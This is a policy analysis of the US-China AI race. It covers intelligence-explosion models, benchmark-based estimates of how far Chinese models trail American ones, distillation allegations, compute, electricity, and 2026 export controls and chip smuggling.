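Assuming a fixed delay may be too favorable to the follower. Companies that expect an intelligence explosion have more reason to keep secrets, and fewer people would know those secrets if AI did the research. Some ideas also work best with a lot of compute. According to research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, improvements have made the main phase of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. A follower with fewer chips may therefore gain less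 from the same idea. But a follower with strong AI of its own might need less time to work out what the leader had done.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models leakage differently. Leakage closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, on top of the follower's own research. Gan chose this figure to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. These numbers come from the scenario, not from measurements of China.

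In the model, catching up can take longer than the original lead because there is less left to copy as the gap closes, so the follower has to rely on its own research. In Gan's scenario, that research is about 13% as fast as the leader's when both are at the same level. Copying keeps the follower close but can't put it ahead. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

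### If software has limits

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Suppose the limit is 100 in the model with *d* = 0.5. The leader reaches it after 1.8 years, when it is 12 times ahead. The follower reaches it six months later, which ends the leader's advantage. If both countries stay on the same curve, the period of greatest advantage lasts only months, and the first-mover argument depends on what the leader can do in those months.

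Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research. They reached this range by comparing AI training with human learning and estimating how far human learning falls short of the best possible. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider, which makes a very dramatic explosion more likely than their model suggests.

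Self-improvement might stall at different levels in the two countries. Ord lists several things that could stop it before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, including the available chips, the training data and flaws in the AI that began the process. The country that was behind could end up ahead if it had better data or a better starting design.

The time needed to produce each improved AI also limits how far a lead can widen. Ord thinks this time is very unlikely to shrink close to zero. Once it stops shrinking, he considers a fast but steady rate of growth plausible, and the leader's advantage would then stop widening. If each generation took three months and was four times as good as the last, a six-month lead would equal two generations, or a factor of 16. Companies could delay this limit by using some of their software gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden's forecast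 hardly changed when they allowed for that. They still gave about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

### The best case for each side

The case for a widening lead doesn't require *d* to be positive. If automation makes research several times faster and the leader automates first, each month of its lead represents more progress. More compute would make the leader faster still. Cunningham and colleagues think small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their capability and power. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The weakest part of this case is how long the wider lead would last, since the follower may copy the leader's methods or reach the same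 limits soon afterward.

The gap might stay small for several reasons. By the estimate above, today's feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips, and a follower that can use the leader's ideas doesn't have to match its research. The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get rapidly better at tasks with checkable answers, such as optimizing algorithms or proving theorems, while improving slowly at everything else. The leader would then pull away only in those tasks. But if progress becomes much faster, the gap will stay small only if followers also take less time to copy the leader, and a lead limited to certain tasks would still be worrying if they included hacking.

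A lead therefore seems easier to widen temporarily than permanently. To widen it temporarily, one country only has to speed up its progress greatly before the other does. For the lead to stay wider, that country's ideas must also leak slowly, or it must keep an advantage in compute that leaked ideas can't offset.

### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies already have much of the data needed to estimate *d*. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the cost of running AI researchers, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says OpenAI's growing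 use of such agents is striking but not strong evidence that an explosion is six months away.

Experiments would be more informative than spending figures. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labor, then see which made more difference to their progress. Human teams are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

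The most direct test of *d* would be to check whether the doubling time of software keeps falling when compute and staff are held constant. Ord also wants frontier labs to report how long each generation takes to produce, because that time limits how fast self-improvement can go.

None of this would show how quickly a follower can copy. To find that out, researchers would have to record how long it took, after a leading lab first used each improvement, before rivals could use it too. If that delay shortened as fast as progress accelerated, even an intelligence explosion wouldn't widen the gap in software.

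## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

The six-month lead in those examples is close to what testers have measured. On most tests of overall ability in the spring and summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best released American ones. On other measures, the gap was a few weeks or a few percent. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably longer than the tests show.

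In late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model, Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* notes that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted an estimate of two to three months from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University.

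### What each estimate measures

To estimate the gap in months, testers usually take a Chinese model and work out how long ago an American model first did as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Its comparison of the two countries ends in December 2025. For early 2026, it has compared open-weight models with closed ones, which can serve as a rough substitute because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

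The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, runs its own tests and keeps some private. It has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's new model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but it explains its methods and checked its setup by reproducing Zhipu's own scores on two public benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

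CNAS's *Red Lines* report, which Huxiu republished in Chinese in September, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. The estimate relies on published benchmarks for models from around the start of 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent solves software problems by typing commands, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 56.2%, between two American models, GPT-5.2 at 54% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 65%.

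In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indexes soon after its launch and got two very different gaps. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores rather than dates. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with a smaller gap measured in July.

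| Source | What it compares | Date of the evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability of Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability of open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CNAS | Results on published benchmarks | Around the start of 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
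| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Scores of the top models | October 2026 | About 3%, down from 9% in May |
| Ahmed | A forecast | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

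### Why the estimates differ so much

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on the test, so it doesn't measure how far behind one of them is in time. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about 2% lower than the 92.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, one of CAISI's private programming tests, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, 48% lower than Mythos Preview's 80.1%. Nearly every strong model gets close to full marks on the science test, so a lab could improve its model for months and barely change the score.

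The same problem affects Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A month later, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, though both findings could be right.

The measured gap also depends on the subjects tested. Chinese models do especially well at coding, so a score based mostly on code can make them look closer to American models than they are in other subjects. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, by scaling01's count. On that index, Kimi K3 looks only weeks behind. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included 12 tests of agents, 12 of vision and 8 of coding, but no serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tried Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

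Companies can also train models for public benchmarks, using either the test questions themselves or very similar ones. Zhipu described GLM-5.2 as falling between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language and pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Zhipu's comparison.

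American companies train for public benchmarks too. Unlike SWE-bench's questions, PortBench's are secret, but they also take longer, since they involve rewriting a whole program rather than fixing one bug. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a weakness at long tasks rather than practice on the public questions.

Comparisons of released models also leave out models that American companies haven't released yet. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training their next models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, as new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI passed it. Chinese labs may have unreleased models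 as well.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest when a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when outlets publish headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It then grows until the next strong Chinese release. Charts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American technology policy group SCSP, show this happening after DeepSeek released R1. The gap on Epoch AI's index fell to about 3 points in January 2025 and rose back to about 9 by November.

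### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and published a score only on its own version of the Capabilities Index. scaling01 converted that score to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Kimi K3 appeared on July 16 with a preliminary score of about 155.5, about 5.5 points lower. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, 5.5 points is a little under five months of progress.

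Comparing Kimi K3 with earlier American models gives a similar estimate of the gap. It ranked between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before it.

But Kimi K3 came out more than three months after Mythos Preview and still hadn't matched it. The time China needs to match a particular American model has to be counted forward from that model's announcement. scaling01 extended each company's trend and expected Moonshot to reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview, and Zhipu about a week later. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027, or 11 months after Mythos Preview. The forward-looking gap is longer because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than usual.

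Eight months after the announcement, no Chinese model has clearly matched Mythos Preview in overall ability. Zhipu said in August that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on one cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The result is self-reported and covers only cybersecurity.

The forecasts may also be too early. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Zhipu's plans, that the company's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a November release and could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it perform like models three or four times its size. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, which would put its next one in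 January, nine months after Mythos Preview. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which would put the model at least 15 months after Mythos Preview.

A gap of the same number of months can also mean a larger difference in ability than before. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 25 points a year, counting Mythos Preview. Five months at that pace is about 10 points, compared with 6 at the usual pace. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind, and at least four. He thought the gap was fewer months than before but added that "the months are denser now".

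### Distillation and the accusations

American companies and officials say one reason Chinese models are so close is that they learned from American ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This works even on a closed model, because a developer needs only the model's answers, or its grades for a weaker model's work, not its parameters.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes, and companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The complaint is that Chinese companies got access to American models by deception. Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese-owned companies, but intermediaries called transfer stations pass requests to these models while hiding who sent them.

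SCSP collected Anthropic's allegations. The company attributes these numbers of exchanges with Claude to four Chinese developers:

- Alibaba: more than 28.8 million
- MiniMax: more than 13 million
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000

Anthropic counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these numbers and that they cover different periods. In July, Anthropic, which competes with these companies, cited unauthorized distillation when it called for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

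In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies described companies buying subscriptions to the models in bulk and training on the output. The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate the cost of training its V3 model, which the company put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance.

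Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. Its report, which Deccan Chronicle carried, is strong evidence that the practice is common, but it doesn't establish that any particular company used fake accounts.

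### How much distillation contributes

Nobody has produced a credible figure for how much of China's progress comes from distillation. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores don't show how much comes from distillation and how much from Chinese companies' own engineering. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and single it out because American companies might be able to stop it. They want to know how much Chinese ability is homegrown because that affects how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down.

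The delay to GLM-5.5, a flagship model, is the most direct evidence that distillation matters. One of The Business Times' sources said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, which would mean that answers from American models had been helping the model's development. But this is one anonymous person's account, and new limits on computing power also threaten the model.

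Anthropic's own figures suggest that more copying doesn't reliably lead to more success. Moonshot made the strongest Chinese model of the summer with about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax. DeepSeek had far fewer than Alibaba, yet it has been among China's leading developers throughout. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies may have taken more from OpenAI or escaped detection.

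The number of exchanges also limits how much distillation could have helped. If each exchange averaged 1,000 words, Moonshot's would total 3.4 billion words, while developers use trillions in the first stage of training, when a model acquires its general knowledge. Distilled answers would matter more in the later stage, when the model learns to reason and use tools from a smaller number of good examples. Mowshowitz, who calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", thinks Moonshot is closer to American labs in this later stage than in the first. Distillation could explain this, but so could a shortage of chips, because the first stage has traditionally taken the most compute.

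scaling01 tried to detect distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute and weaker models to help them. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate. Chinese labs could have improved faster because they trained for the kinds of task on the index, or because it is easier to follow than to lead.

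### Engineering, talent and shared work

Chinese labs have also had to get more out of less computing power. One way to do this is to simplify attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. In its basic form, attention compares every piece with every other, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found ways to pick out the most relevant pieces and reduce the complexity of the calculation about tenfold. A lab that saves computing power this way can train a better model or run more experiments on the same chips.

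This explains Chinese models' low prices better than their high scores, which are close to American models' scores partly because of model size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of Cursor, a coding company, that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot needed a much larger model to beat Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose.

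Following is easier than leading because the leader has already found out what works. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in January that Chinese teams can reproduce a proven idea within months. That takes talented engineers, and even Anthropic accepts that China has them. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own rather than improvements to existing approaches, which is consistent with Chinese labs being very good at following.

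When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's parameters, every other Chinese lab can study and build on them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, while three American companies dominate the frontier. With so many Chinese companies trying, China can stay close even if most of them have a bad year. Americans can download the published models too, but Chinese labs have more to learn from them because they are behind.

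Stopping distillation would probably widen the gap, but not back to the three years it was in 2022, because Chinese labs would still have their engineering, talent and access to shared work.

### What the gap means for automated research

Automated AI research depends most on long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. Suppose one model gets each step of a project right 99% of the time and another 97%. If any mistake ruins the project, the first model will complete a 100-step project 37% of the time and the second 5%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller.

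Tests of long tasks tend to show larger gaps. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's earlier tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the newer model of that name, but OpenAI ran the test itself and the results may not be comparable.

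The pattern extends beyond hacking to tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax tasks and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview. Kimi K3 never passed. Some American models also did badly, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.8%.

Software is the main exception, and it is the subject closest to AI research. GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. scaling01 also found Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, which help experiments run faster. Chinese labs may therefore be able to automate the engineering in AI research almost as well as American labs, but be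 further behind on long projects without a clear measure of success. Giving the best models from both countries the same open-ended research problem would be a better test than any of these.

Chinese researchers can also use American models, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count this help among the sources of Chinese capability. An engineer in Beijing who reaches Claude through a transfer station has much the same assistant as a paying customer in California. Anthropic's own researchers can have a better one, as they did for the six weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview. If American companies kept their best research models to themselves for longer, Chinese labs couldn't use or distill them in the meantime and would have to rely more on their own models.

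## Chips, electricity, money and export controls

An AI that does research runs on chips, which its developer needs money to buy and electricity to power. The United States has far more chips and money than China, while China has far more electricity. Most recent estimates put America's total compute at six to nine times China's, but they don't all count the same things.

### Counting compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* that the five largest American developers will average about ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones at the end of 2026. It puts the ratio between the two countries at about eight to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine to one between the countries, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart.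 The estimates are close for the countries but not for the companies, which do the research.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million. The gap in total computing power is larger, because the average American chip is more powerful.

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on how much computing power Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate depends heavily on one assumption. ChinaTalk calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only a fifth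 of its chips are in use on average. If two-fifths were in use, the estimate would fall to 1.4 million.

Rented chips complicate the comparison further, because Chinese companies can use chips in other countries over the internet. ByteDance, for example, rented more than 2,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could add more than 60% to China's compute.

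Suppose data centers in the United States hold 900 units of compute and those in China hold 100. The ratio by location is nine to one. If Chinese companies rent 60 of the American units, they have 160 to use and everyone else has 840, so the ratio by user is about five to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. That partly explains why its ratio, about six to one, is lower than Parrack's.

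### What China can make itself

Chinese factories supply much less of the country's compute than these ratios suggest. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute gave a Senate committee IFP's estimates of that year's chip production to argue for stricter controls (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, the United States would produce about 6.89 million and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to one. American companies also sell chips to other countries, so not all of that production adds to American compute, but China clearly couldn't have kept the overall ratio below ten to one without foreign chips.

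Huawei's chips are also weaker. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's own plans showed that its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one. Feith testified that the new Ascend 950PR, which Huawei had by then been selling for three months, still lagged behind the H100.

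One cause is a shortage of manufacturing equipment. The most advanced chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits, and American pressure on the Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, has to use older methods, but it is still expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for its more advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Using all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips would yield tens of millions of dies a year.

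But a die is only the bare piece of silicon. To make a useful AI chip, a manufacturer must combine it with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies the processor with data quickly. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* lists this memory and advanced chip production as China's two largest gaps. This is one reason a forecast of dies can look much better than an estimate of finished computing power.

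Chinese labs are finding ways around the memory shortage. As a model writes, it stores data about the text so far in fast memory. MiniMax's new M4 model needs a quarter of the space for this data that the previous version did, and MiniMax moved most of the data to ordinary solid-state drives. M4 runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to Yicai's *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026) ("ByteDance responds on its progress in adopting domestic chips").

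Training a model is harder than running a finished one, but ByteDance has completed the first stage of training for its Seed-OSS models entirely on Chinese chips. It describes this as preparation for larger training runs. However, Epoch AI found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that leading Chinese developers, including ByteDance, still relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

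### Electricity, money and people

China has about 3,400 gigawatts of installed generating capacity, roughly two and a half times the American total, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). In 2024 alone it added 370 gigawatts, more than a quarter of total American capacity. Most of that was wind and solar power, which produce well below their full capacity on average, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's lead. Under a 2022 plan called "East Data, West Compute", China sends work that doesn't need quick responses, such as training models, to western provinces with cheap surplus power.

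PJM, which operates the largest regional grid in the United States, recently tried to buy enough future capacity to meet its reliability target but fell six gigawatts short, even at the highest price its rules allow. Morgan Stanley expects data centers to leave the country 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. The shortage is also becoming political. Rhodium describes a growing backlash against data centers in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won Congress.

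The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that American data center projects move faster than those in most other countries, and that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It warns that the grid, permits and local opposition make this lead fragile.

So far, electricity shortages hold back American labs less than chip shortages hold back Chinese ones. China can use its extra electricity to run a larger number of less efficient chips, but only if it can make or buy them. American companies can get more power by building their own gas turbines, and they have plenty of money to do so.

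Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Yicai reports that state-owned China Telecom is seeking 5,248 AI servers for up to 25.8 billion yuan, or a little under $4 billion.

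Money and chips also attract researchers. IFP notes that China produces more science and engineering PhD graduates than the United States. But Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says many Chinese AI researchers move to American labs for the higher pay, the talented colleagues and the much larger supply of compute.

### How the controls changed

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and added AI chips in 2022, according to CNAS. The US government tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration also capped exports of compute to most other countries, partly to stop China from getting chips through those countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the caps, but didn't replace them.

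Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025, his administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The administration allowed H20 sales again in July and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December. The H200 belongs to the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, which remain off limits. But according to IFP, its processing power is still almost ten times the export-control threshold.

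The Commerce Department set fairly strict conditions for H200 licenses in 2026. For instance, officials must refuse a sale that would take chips away from American customers, as IFP explains. Despite the approval, China hadn't received any H200s as of April, Feith told the Senate. He thought Beijing's reluctance might be as much to blame as Washington's conditions, since some Chinese officials want the country's labs to depend on Huawei. The licensing policy was apparently still in place in December, because Rhodium treats its reversal as something a stricter administration might do.

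Washington has also applied export controls to an AI model itself. According to Cain's Spectator article *China has subverted the AI race* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and an export-control order then suspended access to it until July 1. The suspension lasted about three weeks at most, too short to change the balance between the two countries. But it set a precedent that could matter much more if Washington came to believe a model could automate AI research.

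### The November rule

Until this autumn, the controls left two large gaps outside China. Dropping the Biden rule appears to have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Blackwell servers. The Commerce Department said on May 31, 2026, that such sales need a license. Chinese companies could still legally rent chips abroad, because the controls applied to moving chips across a border, which renting doesn't require.

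On November 15, days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the department released a rule on renting. BIS (2026), the bureau that administers export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Rhodium calls it the biggest step of its kind in Trump's second term. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

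- **Rented chips.** Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.
- **Risky destinations.** Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a license, with an exception for American companies operating there.
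- **Foreign factories.** Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made abroad.

The limit for rented chips is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That equals about 760 H100s, so ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway would far exceed it. Companies can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several connected data centers, because the rule counts them together.

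The rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from building data centers in the United States and using them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in *No Red Flags*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry.

### Chips that get through anyway

Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. In October, Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm had found 32 B300s through systems linked to China Telecom's network.

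Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though they can't show exactly which chips were inside.

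Smuggled chips are expensive. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that in late November, dealers there were openly selling the servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. At that markup, a Chinese lab gets only a fifth or a sixth as many chips for its money. The controls work like a very high tax, which is a serious burden for a young company such as Moonshot but less of one for a state willing to pay.

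Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days in November during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The board reinstated him after hearing from senior officials, and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Huang then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

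Even before the new rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners abroad to reserve at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). After the rule, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale, a surge that one dealer attributed to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). If many of those chips end up in China, the attempt to stop rentals to Chinese customers will have increased smuggling.

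### Do controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Export controls have clearly made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese labs, as the labs' leaders say. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judged that the controls had substantially slowed China despite late and leaky enforcement. It explained China's strong models by arguing that controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. A lab can gather enough chips to train one good model but still lack the chips to serve millions of customers or try many new ideas. Chan told Congress that Chinese startups are also short of capital, so the controls aren't the only cause of the chip shortage.

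Opponents of the export controls argue that scarcity gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese companies seemed to introduce their own chips faster as the controls tightened. Consistent with this, China Mobile began buying 52,160 chips for AI systems in November, about two and a half times as many as in its previous purchasing round, according to Yicai. DeepSeek has published software for running its models efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes it easier for other companies to switch from Nvidia.

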